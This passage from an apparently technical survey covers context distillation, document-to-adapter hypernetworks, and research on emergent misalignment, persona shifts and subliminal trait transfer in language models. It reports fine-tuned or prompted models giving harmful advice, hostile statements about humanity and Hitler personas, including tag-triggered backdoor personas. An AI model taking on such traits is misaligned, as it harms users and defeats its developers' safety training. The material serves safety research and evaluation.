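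They graded the answers both strictly, requiring every detail, and leniently, allowing omissions but no errors. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without naming the event.

| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |
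| Fine-tuning on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |

When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, strict accuracy after distillation fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% from ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. The original model could answer 91% of the questions with the article in its prompt, so distillation probably failed to transfer some of the teacher's ability. The method therefore depends heavily on good worked answers, which here came from a much stronger model.

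The indirect questions are the paper's only test of inferences beyond what the articles directly state. Self-distillation's 18-point lead over fine-tuning on the same answers is encouraging, but a model might answer the question about aid from a single trained answer that mentions foreign help, without combining any information. When searching for settings, the researchers also allowed four passes through the data for self-distillation and only two for fine-tuning. They say that fine-tuning seldom improved after one pass, so this is a minor objection.

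Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer at every step. The method also needs a model that learns well from its prompt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning on science questions, but it did 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion.

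### How much earlier skill survives

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages abilities the model already had. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this damage after training on each of three new skills, but not after training on the disaster articles. They used six benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, on which the original model averaged 65.5.

| New skill | New-task accuracy, fine-tuning | New-task accuracy, self-distillation | Earlier skills, fine-tuning | Earlier skills, self-distillation |
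| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on earlier skills by 5 to 12 points, and self-distillation lowered it by at most 1. Instruction following fell the most, from 74.3 to 35.3 after fine-tuning on science questions and to 66.8 after self-distillation. That 7.5-point drop after self-distillation barely shows in the average, so a developer who depends on one skill should test it separately.

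Ye and colleagues found smaller differences. After training on Frozen Lake, instruction following was 66.7% with on-policy distillation and 65.4% with off-policy distillation, down from 67.3%. Both methods use a teacher close to the original model, which may explain why neither did much harm. On the tool task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that their prompted teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away.

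Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, explain the difference by modeling reasoning as a path through a graph. The teacher gets a hint about a few essential steps. At every other step, its predictions match the student's, so the loss there is zero and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning on a complete path also changes the probabilities of routine steps that other tasks rely on. The proof assumes that the model can already handle the routine steps and that a hint affects only the steps it names. Real demonstrations probably affect a model's predictions more widely, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

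Self-distillation can also preserve a model's habit of reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons in writing, on medical answers that included no reasoning. Fine-tuning shortened its responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. After self-distillation, responses averaged 4,200 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

The student can also pick up unwanted habits. Shenfeld and colleagues' student models sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed such phrases.

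### When the original prompt returns

Wang, Chen and colleagues (June 2026), in *When Context Returns*, reported that giving a distilled student its original prompt again often lowers accuracy, though it should make little difference if the student has absorbed the prompt. They ran on-policy distillation in 14 configurations of task and model, mostly with Ye and colleagues' tasks, and tested each student with and without the prompt. They classed giving the prompt again as harmful in eight configurations.

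Their tables show lower accuracy with the prompt than without it in nine configurations, by more than 9 points in four and by about 2 points or less in the others. Before distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 73.2% of medical questions correctly with the prompt. After distillation, it answered 74.8% correctly without the prompt but only 65.3% with it. Distillation had therefore made the model worse at using the prompt, as sometimes happened when Park and colleagues trained models on news items and then showed them the news.

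The researchers also report a harm rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong when the prompt is added back. It reached 41.2% for Qwen3-4B on Frozen Lake. But the model played each game once per condition with random sampling, so some wins would have become losses even if the prompt had no effect. The drop in its win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence that the prompt hurt performance. In one math configuration, accuracy was practically the same with and without the prompt, so the 15.9% harm rate there may be mostly sampling noise.

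Wang and colleagues' explanation is simple. The distillation loss covers only the student's predictions without the prompt. The same weights also produce its predictions with the prompt, and nothing in the loss keeps those from getting worse. Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

L = L_reverse + β KL( S(· | x) ‖ S(· | c, x) )

The new term measures how far the student's predictions with the prompt are from its predictions without it. The algorithm treats the predictions without the prompt as a fixed target, or anchor, so this term changes only how the student responds when the prompt is present. The weight β was 0.5 in most experiments. The method adds one pass through the model per training step and reuses the answers the student has already written.

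A small KL divergence limits how much the prompt can change the student's accuracy. If the divergence over a whole answer is K nats, the chance of a correct answer can change by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. Small differences at each token add up, so the limit is less useful for long answers.

The anchor lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 points. The share of questions that students got right both with and without the prompt rose by an average of 5.3 points. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and accuracy without it hardly changed.

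Adding the anchor lowered accuracy with the prompt in four configurations. In all four, the student trained by ordinary distillation had still benefited from the prompt. The largest loss was on Frozen Lake, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Ordinary distillation gave a win rate of 73.4% without the prompt and 86.5% with it. With the anchor, the win rate was 74.5% without the prompt and 70.1% with it. An anchor makes sense only if the student has already learned most of what the prompt offers.

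Every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The main experiments also don't test a revised prompt, which matters in practice. A student can satisfy the anchor by ignoring the old price list whenever it appears, and it might then also ignore next month's list.

### Turning a document into an adapter in one pass

Context distillation needs a separate training run for every document. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, can replace these runs. Developers train it once on a large collection of documents. It then takes a document as input and produces a LoRA adapter, which lets the language model answer questions about the document without having it in context.

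Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train theirs with the forward distillation loss. If H(c) is the adapter for document c, the student's weights are θ + H(c). The language model's own weights θ stay fixed, and the gradient steps change only the hypernetwork. It works in three stages:

1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the model's internal activity at each layer.
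2. Eight learned queries pick out information from that activity, and each produces one row of the LoRA matrix A and one column of B.
3. For a long document, the hypernetwork processes chunks separately and joins their adapters, so that k chunks give an adapter of rank 8k.

On SQuAD's questions about short passages, Gemma-2-2B with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in the prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second. Ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds per passage and did worse.

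The reason is that the student learned to answer the questions it practiced far better than it learned the passage. In a smaller test on 100 of these passages, distillation on 20 generated questions per passage reached 51% of the score the model gets with the passage in its prompt, and 100 questions raised this to 65%. Distillation on the test question itself reached 99%. Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% on the same passages, perhaps because its hypernetwork had been trained on questions about a huge number of other documents.

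SHINE (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from February 2026, attaches extra memory tokens to the document. A small transformer combines the activity at these tokens across all layers and turns it into an adapter. The hypernetwork first trains on 6 billion tokens, learning to make the model reproduce or complete texts. It then trains on questions with reference answers, which it learns to imitate instead of a prompted teacher's answers.

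On a test with 15 questions per passage, SHINE scored 55.6 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalizes missing and extra words. Qwen3-8B scored 69.4 with the passage in its prompt, 33.0 after fine-tuning on generated conversations about the passage, and 23.2 with neither. SHINE took 0.3 seconds per passage, compared with 29 seconds for fine-tuning.

### A matched comparison

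The two hypernetworks used different language models and training data, so their published scores are hard to compare. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, retrained both on Qwen3-4B with the same documents and questions and the same size of adapter. They added their own hypernetwork, CLIK, which generates the whole adapter jointly. When the question came with an instruction to output only the answer, the F1 scores were:

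| Method | SQuAD | ROPES | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 24.5 | 47.5 |
| No document | 15.1 | 35.6 | 20.7 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 29.6 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| SHINE | 35.2 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 18.7 |
| CLIK | 46.3 | 49.4 | 28.7 | 12.1 | 29.2 |

None of the hypernetworks came close to in-context learning on most of these tests. On ROPES, a set of questions about applying background knowledge, the model got 62% of its in-context score without the document. The relative scores that Charakorn and colleagues report, which compare an adapter with in-context learning, can therefore make the adapter look better than it is.

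Part of the shortfall comes from the form of the answers. Doc-to-LoRA's answers on SQuAD contained 79% of the words in the reference answers, but only 20% of the words it wrote matched them. It had stored many of the facts but did not follow the instruction to be brief. The training data had long answers and no such instruction, which probably put all three hypernetworks at a disadvantage. CLIK also used about three times as much training compute as the other two, but a CLIK variant that generates only part of the adapter for each document used less compute than either and still had a higher average score.

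### Very large models and several documents

Earlier hypernetworks of this kind had worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built one for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Most of the hypernetwork does not depend on which language model it is used with, so they first trained it with little compute on five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They then fitted new input and output layers to DeepSeek and trained the whole system further. This last stage took 64 GPUs about three days.

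They tested only how well the adapted model could predict the document itself. At each position, the model saw the instruction "Reproduce the document." and the true text so far, then predicted the next token. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, its first choice was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for DeepSeek without the adapter. The adapter removed about 59% of the errors, but the remaining errors, about 15 in every 100 tokens, could include the names and amounts in a contract.

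The hypernetwork failed on texts longer than those it was trained on. The adapter hardly helped at 8,192 tokens, and at 16,384 accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%, far below the unmodified model's. Devine and colleagues leave question answering to later work, so the experiment shows that the method can store text in a very large model, but not that the model can use that text.

A company with hundreds of documents also has to combine their adapters. Joining them side by side preserves each one, but the rank and memory grow with every document. Averaging N adapters keeps the size fixed and the part they share at full strength, but reduces the part specific to each document to 1/N of its strength.

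Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that generated adapters have an unusually large shared part. The average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.89 for SHINE, 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and below 0.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding SHINE's adapters together would therefore mostly amplify what they have in common.

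Yang and colleagues' method merges the documents before the hypernetwork turns its internal representations of them into weights. It averages these representations, adds a learned correction, and generates a single adapter of the usual size. The researchers report consistent gains over merging the finished adapters. Each question in their SQuAD and MS MARCO tests concerned one passage of the set, so the gains show that the merged adapter retained more facts, but they don't show whether the model could combine facts from different passages.

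### Recall, reversals and deductions

None of the main experiments in these papers tests reversals. Such a test would distill a document that introduces a person as a film's director, then ask who directed the film, with no training examples that go from the film to its director. The Internalizer's test doesn't measure this, because reproducing a document requires its facts only in their original order.

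In ordinary context distillation, the teacher has the document in its prompt and can easily reverse a fact. The result from the 100 SQuAD passages suggests that the student would learn the reversal only if some training question calls for it. If the questions all ask what Daphne Barrington directed, the student may well fail when asked who directed the film. Distillation would then have the same weakness as training on written inferences.

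A hypernetwork could in principle do better than fine-tuning on one document, because its training can reward the general skill of writing adapters that support questions in both directions. If it trains on many documents with such questions, it might learn to do this for any new document. This would be easy to test by generating adapters for Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities and asking the reversed questions.

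HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA provide some evidence on deductions, because their questions need several facts from the supplied text. In its developers' own tests, SHINE scored 59.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 26.9 without the document and 68.7 with the document in the prompt. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 60.2, compared with 48.7 for in-context learning. However, SHINE had trained on question-answering datasets with reference answers, which probably taught it the expected answer format, so the higher score on 2WikiMultihopQA doesn't show that its adapters support better reasoning than the text does.

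In Zhong and colleagues' matched comparison, Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE scored about the same as the model with no document, or worse, on these questions. CLIK gained 6 to 14 points, which is modest evidence of deduction. Part of that gain could reflect recall, because these datasets draw on Wikipedia and a model may already know one of the two facts. None of these experiments tested a model on a question that requires two invented facts, each distilled from a separate document.

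### Checking what a distillation carried over

A developer should start with four scores on the same questions: the original model and the distilled model, each with and without the prompt. The share of the prompt's benefit that the distillation carried over is

share = (distilled, no prompt − original, no prompt) / (original, with prompt − original, no prompt)

For CLIK, this share is 56% on SQuAD and 18% on HotpotQA. The share means little if the prompt hardly helped the original model. All four conditions must use the same answer format and the same rule about written reasoning.

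For behavior:

- Test inputs that differ from the training questions, and look for phrases that refer to a missing text.
- Put the original prompt back, then try a revised one. The model should follow the revision.
- Compare earlier skills one by one, not only as an average.

For facts:

- Ask for free-text answers to questions that the distillation did not use, and grade names and numbers separately.
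- Distill two copies of a document that differ in one invented fact. Each model should give its own document's version. Zhong and colleagues designed this probe to separate what an adapter stores from what the model already believed.

For inferences:

- Ask reversed questions, and make sure that no training question or teacher's answer states the fact in that direction.
- Ask two-hop questions whose facts come from different documents, both with and without written reasoning.
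- Include false reversals and other conclusions that the documents don't support.

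## Changes in character from examples in context and from fine-tuning

Distillation sometimes gave students an unintended habit, such as referring to a text they had not received. Other unintended changes can be much larger. Examples of bad behavior on one narrow subject can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and harmless facts can change who the model claims to be. Both in-context learning and fine-tuning can cause such changes, but examples that cause them with one method may have no effect with the other.

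### How to test for a change in conduct

Researchers call an answer misaligned if it is harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training subject. The content of the bad answers must also lie outside that subject, and the increase must not simply result from a loss of ability. A model that answers every question with faulty code does not meet this definition. It makes sense to apply the same conditions when examples in a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, cause the increase.

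A data-matched comparison has four steps:

1. Prepare a set of narrow bad examples and a control set with the same questions and harmless answers.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, and put each set in the prompt of an unchanged copy.
3. Ask all four copies the same questions on unrelated subjects, many times each.
4. Have another language model, the judge, score each answer for harm and separately for coherence, without telling it which copy wrote the answer.

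For each method, the effect is the misalignment rate with the bad examples minus the rate with harmless control examples. Suppose fine-tuning gives 12% with the bad examples and 3% with the controls, while in-context learning gives 7% and 1%. The effects are then 9 and 6 percentage points. The control matters because fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) therefore compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code.

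Both methods also need the examples in the same format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote training examples from requests for advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content. The misalignment rate was about half as high with the code format as with the advice format.

The test needs many answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses eight questions with 30 answers each, which is a common design. If 2% of those 240 answers are misaligned, the result depends on about five of them. Judges add further uncertainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same answers twice for Schreiber and Goldstein, 94% of the scores were identical, but it agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini. An experimenter should use one judge throughout and check a sample by hand.

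Some test questions should resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. It then appeared aligned on the standard questions, but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) was about coding.

### Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The training data never mentioned misalignment or deception, but the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and hostile statements about humanity.

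The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. That is still a surprising change, but 6% is a better estimate of how often it occurs.

A control experiment suggests that the code alone did not cause the misalignment. The misalignment disappeared when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for a security class, even though the assistant's answers were the same. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about the assistant, and writing flawed code on request implies something different from secretly adding flaws to a customer's software.

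Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models they tested, only two, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. The apparent size threshold may be specific to insecure code, since *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters after training on other narrow datasets. These datasets also raised the share of coherent answers from 67% to 99%, which makes it easier to tell misalignment from confusion.

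The misalignment usually appeared late in training. Across the seven runs with a significant effect, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without one. Stopping early is therefore a precaution that gives up little learning on the coding task. However, a checkpoint without a significant effect may still have a small one, and the early checkpoints in these tests may have been misaligned on prompts about code.

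### Emergent misalignment from a prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, prompted Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models with examples of bad answers on a narrow subject. With 16 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough to produce the effect. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and letting a model reason did not reliably prevent it.

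Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between the model's safety objectives and its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. When they tested this idea, instructing the model to prioritize safety reduced misalignment, and instructing it to prioritize following the context increased it. The second result is stronger evidence, because a reminder about safety would probably reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. This explanation doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model has no bad examples in its prompt.

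The highest rate of misalignment from examples in context, 24%, is close to the 20% that Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning. But the two studies used different models and examples, so the similarity doesn't show that the two methods are equally risky. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier version of the in-context study found no misalignment from insecure code but did find some from medical and security examples.

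Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four models fine-tuned on insecure code and to the original models, which received either an instruction to act evil or eight examples of evil answers. A judge scored how evil each answer was from 0 to 100. The researchers also used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each question was from the insecure code.

| Method | Average evil score | Correlation of evil score with distance from the code |
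| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to act evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that resembled the training data. Neither kind of prompt consistently had this effect. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona (a consistent character that the model adopts).

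The fine-tuning result supports that conclusion, but the comparison with prompting is weaker evidence for it. The eight examples in the prompt answered general questions and contained no insecure code, so there was little reason to expect their effect to depend on distance from the code. A fairer test would put the insecure code in the prompt, or measure distance from the eight examples.

### Harmless facts that change a persona

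Harmless examples can change a model's behavior. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him on its own.

With about six facts in its prompt, the model answered as Hitler half of the time when asked for details such as its name. With about ten, it usually did. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and by less, from 91 to 74, on a broader set of 38. As a control, facts about an unremarkable person would show how much the score changes when a model simply stops answering as an AI assistant.

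Berczi and colleagues fit the shift with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low, rises quickly and then levels off. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a general formula for curves of this kind. With N facts in the prompt, the probability of the persona is

p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) σ(b + γN^(1−α)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p₀ and q are the probabilities before and after the shift. The number b is the model's initial belief about the persona and is negative if the persona starts out unlikely. The parameter γ sets how much evidence each fact adds, and α makes later facts count for less because they partly repeat earlier ones. The tipping point, where the curve is halfway from p₀ to q, is N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

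For illustration, let p₀ = 0, q = 1, b = −4.9, γ = 2 and α = 0.5. The probability is then under 1% with no facts, 19% with three, 50% with six (the tipping point), 81% with ten and 95% with 15. Evidence accumulates smoothly, but the model's behavior changes over a narrow range. A test with three facts might therefore miss an effect that would be obvious with ten.

Berczi and colleagues propose that training and context add to the same total:

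log-odds of persona = initial log-odds + change from fine-tuning + change from context

They tested this with GPT-4.1, which answered as Hitler about 90% of the time when its prompt contained enough facts. After fine-tuning on 90 facts, it did so 71% of the time after the second epoch and 99% after the fifth. Adding ordinary AI-assistant answers to the prompt, as evidence against the persona, restored 68% of the lost alignment at the second epoch but only 14% at the fifth. This fits the formula, because 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.9 and 99% to 4.6, and the higher log-odds take much more counterevidence to overcome.

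Other results show that a single total is too simple. A few ordinary answers at first made the persona more likely, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data. In a version where the model had learned to adopt the persona only after a special tag, counterevidence with the tag reduced the persona's rate from 60% to 0%, while counterevidence without the tag increased it to 72%. Explaining this takes at least two totals, one for each context. An S-shaped curve is also weak evidence of belief updating, since many processes with a threshold produce one.

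The two methods differed most clearly on three other datasets: names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. Fine-tuning on each one changes a model's persona, but Berczi and colleagues got essentially no change with up to 90 examples in the prompt. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century, citing the telegraph as a major recent invention.

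Berczi and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs a coherent persona that is common in the pretraining data, such as a famous person. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on bird names produces a coherent 19th-century persona. The examples may instead provide too little evidence for the model to act on in one reading, while repeated gradient steps strengthen a weak inference. Differences between the models may also matter.

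In-context examples and fine-tuning may change different things in a model even when they produce the same answers. Berczi and colleagues describe the in-context personas as largely role-play, which leaves open whether a model whose character has changed believes what it says.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, fine-tuning transfers a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model with the system prompt "You love cats" continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters remove any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the system prompt, but it becomes more likely to name cats as its favorite animal.

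van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect with 10,000 examples per trait. In their most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. But some animals became less popular, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The neutral teacher is an essential control, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that even training on neutral data can change a model's preferences.

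Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, also put the number sequences in the prompt of an unchanged model, but the trait did not appear. The same numbers therefore have a different effect in a prompt than in training.

A simplified model shows why training can transfer a trait that has nothing to do with the data. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. Let g be the gradient of the model's output on some input, so the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · δ. One gradient step on the squared error changes the student's weights by

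step = η(g · δ)g

The dot product of this step with δ is η(g · δ)², which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher or not at all, whatever the input. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the general theorem, which Cloud and colleagues proved for a single, sufficiently small step. The argument requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. In a different base model, the same numbers have no particular connection to the teacher's trait.

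The theorem doesn't guarantee a visible change in behavior, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts mostly like a steering vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector during training. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait.

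Meaningless text can carry some information about a persona in context too. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) collected yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions from models that had just given good or dangerous advice. Mistral Small 24B assigned more probability to unsafe answers when its prompt contained the answers collected after dangerous advice. This effect is hard to compare with subliminal learning because Radmard chose the most revealing questions and measured the probabilities of prepared answers instead of the model's own responses.

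### The dispute over LoRA

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they fine-tuned with LoRA but not when they fine-tuned all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. When the preference was for wolves, students named wolves in 9% of answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. On this evidence, subliminal learning depends on how LoRA restricts changes to the weights.

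Other researchers later ran experiments that contradict that conclusion. They chose the learning rate separately for each rank, and low ranks then transferred the trait well. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more varied data, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results as the dataset grew toward a million examples. LoRA therefore seems to reduce the data needed to transfer the trait, but transfer doesn't require it. The earlier studies had compared ranks under settings that favored some of them.

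Nief and colleagues found that a trait's appearance after training can depend on the system prompt used in testing. A student model trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 1% when tested with Qwen's default system prompt. An experimenter who changes the system prompt between training and testing could wrongly conclude that no trait had transferred.

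### Why training spreads a trait

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could teach a model to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, since both would fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow version if developers add a KL divergence term to the loss. However, the general version achieved a lower loss and was less sensitive to perturbations. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already made general misalignment a useful concept. Gradient descent therefore tends to find the general version first.

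Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different harmful datasets represent general misalignment along the same direction in their internal activity. Li and colleagues dispute that this holds for all datasets. They found that the directions were similar for medical and financial advice (cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model) but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Models may therefore share a direction only when their training datasets have similar formats.

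How far a trait spreads follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rate of the behavior on the training subject, p_in, predicted its rate on another subject, p_out:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a rate into a position on a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes zero. For example, if a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, the predicted unsafe rate on the other subject is 31% when the rate on the training subject is 50%, and 61% when it is 90%.

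The same line often fit models of different sizes and families. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers worked better for unsafe behavior, lowering the slope b for all ten pairs of subjects, but made little difference to flattery.

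### Whether a prompt test can predict training

A prompt test is cheap, and it can reveal some risks before training. But the experiments include several cases in which it would have given false reassurance:

| Examples | Effect in the prompt | Effect after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful medical advice | Broad misalignment | Broad misalignment |
| Insecure code | None in an early test | Broad misalignment in some models |
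| Facts about a notorious person | Persona shift | Persona shift |
| Outdated bird names | None with up to 90 examples | 19th-century persona |
| Numbers from a teacher with a trait | None | Trait transfers to some students |

The two columns often cover different models, so the table can't show how accurate a prompt test would be. It does show that a positive result should be taken seriously and that a negative result doesn't establish that a dataset is safe. Fine-tuning can amplify patterns that the model ignores in its prompt, and in subliminal learning the pattern may exist only as small weight changes in a consistent direction.

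Tests of the model's internal activity look more promising. Blank and colleagues steered the untrained model with the vector from each teacher's system prompt and checked whether it named the corresponding animal. Across 16 animals, this predicted how well students learned the preference, with a correlation of 0.75. Students did not learn a preference for any of the four animals that the steered model failed to name. However, they learned one preference only after ten epochs, so a short run would have made the prediction look wrong. The test also requires knowing which trait to look for.

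For emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues' distance measure correlated with later evil scores at an average of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The measure predicts which questions are most at risk, but not how severe the overall change will be. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted alignment scores from the model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning.

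Mukherjee and colleagues' fitted line can predict an overall rate only after a developer has measured the behavior on the training subject in a fine-tuned model. When they predicted results for a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. For one pair of subjects, the slope was 0.16 in OLMo and 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models, so a line fitted to some models can be very inaccurate for another.

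A developer who plans to fine-tune should therefore screen with the prompt test first, then run a small training pilot with the intended model, data and settings. Testing several checkpoints is worthwhile because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that traits can spike and then fade during training. The developer should also check for unexpected traits, since student models in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) often picked up related preferences too.

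## Checking whether a changed model believes or plays a role

Two models may both answer that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. One of them may apply the figure wherever it matters, while the other only repeats it when asked. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this difference belief depth and measure it with three checks:

1. Does the model use the claim in related work? They ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the temperature.
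2. Does the claim survive challenge? They tell the model that its training included something false, ask it to find the errors in a text that makes the claim, or have a second model argue against it for four turns.
3. Does the model's internal activity treat the claim as true?

"Belief" here means only that a model passes such tests. These tests can give conflicting results. One model, trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

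### How a probe works

The third check uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The experimenter runs known true and false statements through the model and records the activity h, a list of numbers, at the last token in one layer. Fitting the weights w and the constant b then gives a score for any new statement:

s = w · h + b, with p(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

To compare models, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) rescales the scores so that known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1. If falsehoods average −2 and truths average 2, a claim whose score rises from −1.2 to −1.0 moves from 0.20 to 0.25 on the new scale.

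A probe picks up whatever separates the true statements in its training data from the false ones, which may be how likely or ordinary they sound instead of whether they are true. It can also fail when the format changes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, and when they tested it on statements in chat format, it worked well at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B but was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Fine-tuning can also change the direction in which a model represents truth, so that a probe trained beforehand no longer works.

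A probe reading describes a model in a particular context, because a conversation can change the reading without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Information relevant to the conversation changed in this way, while generic facts mostly did not.

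### Implanting 24 false claims

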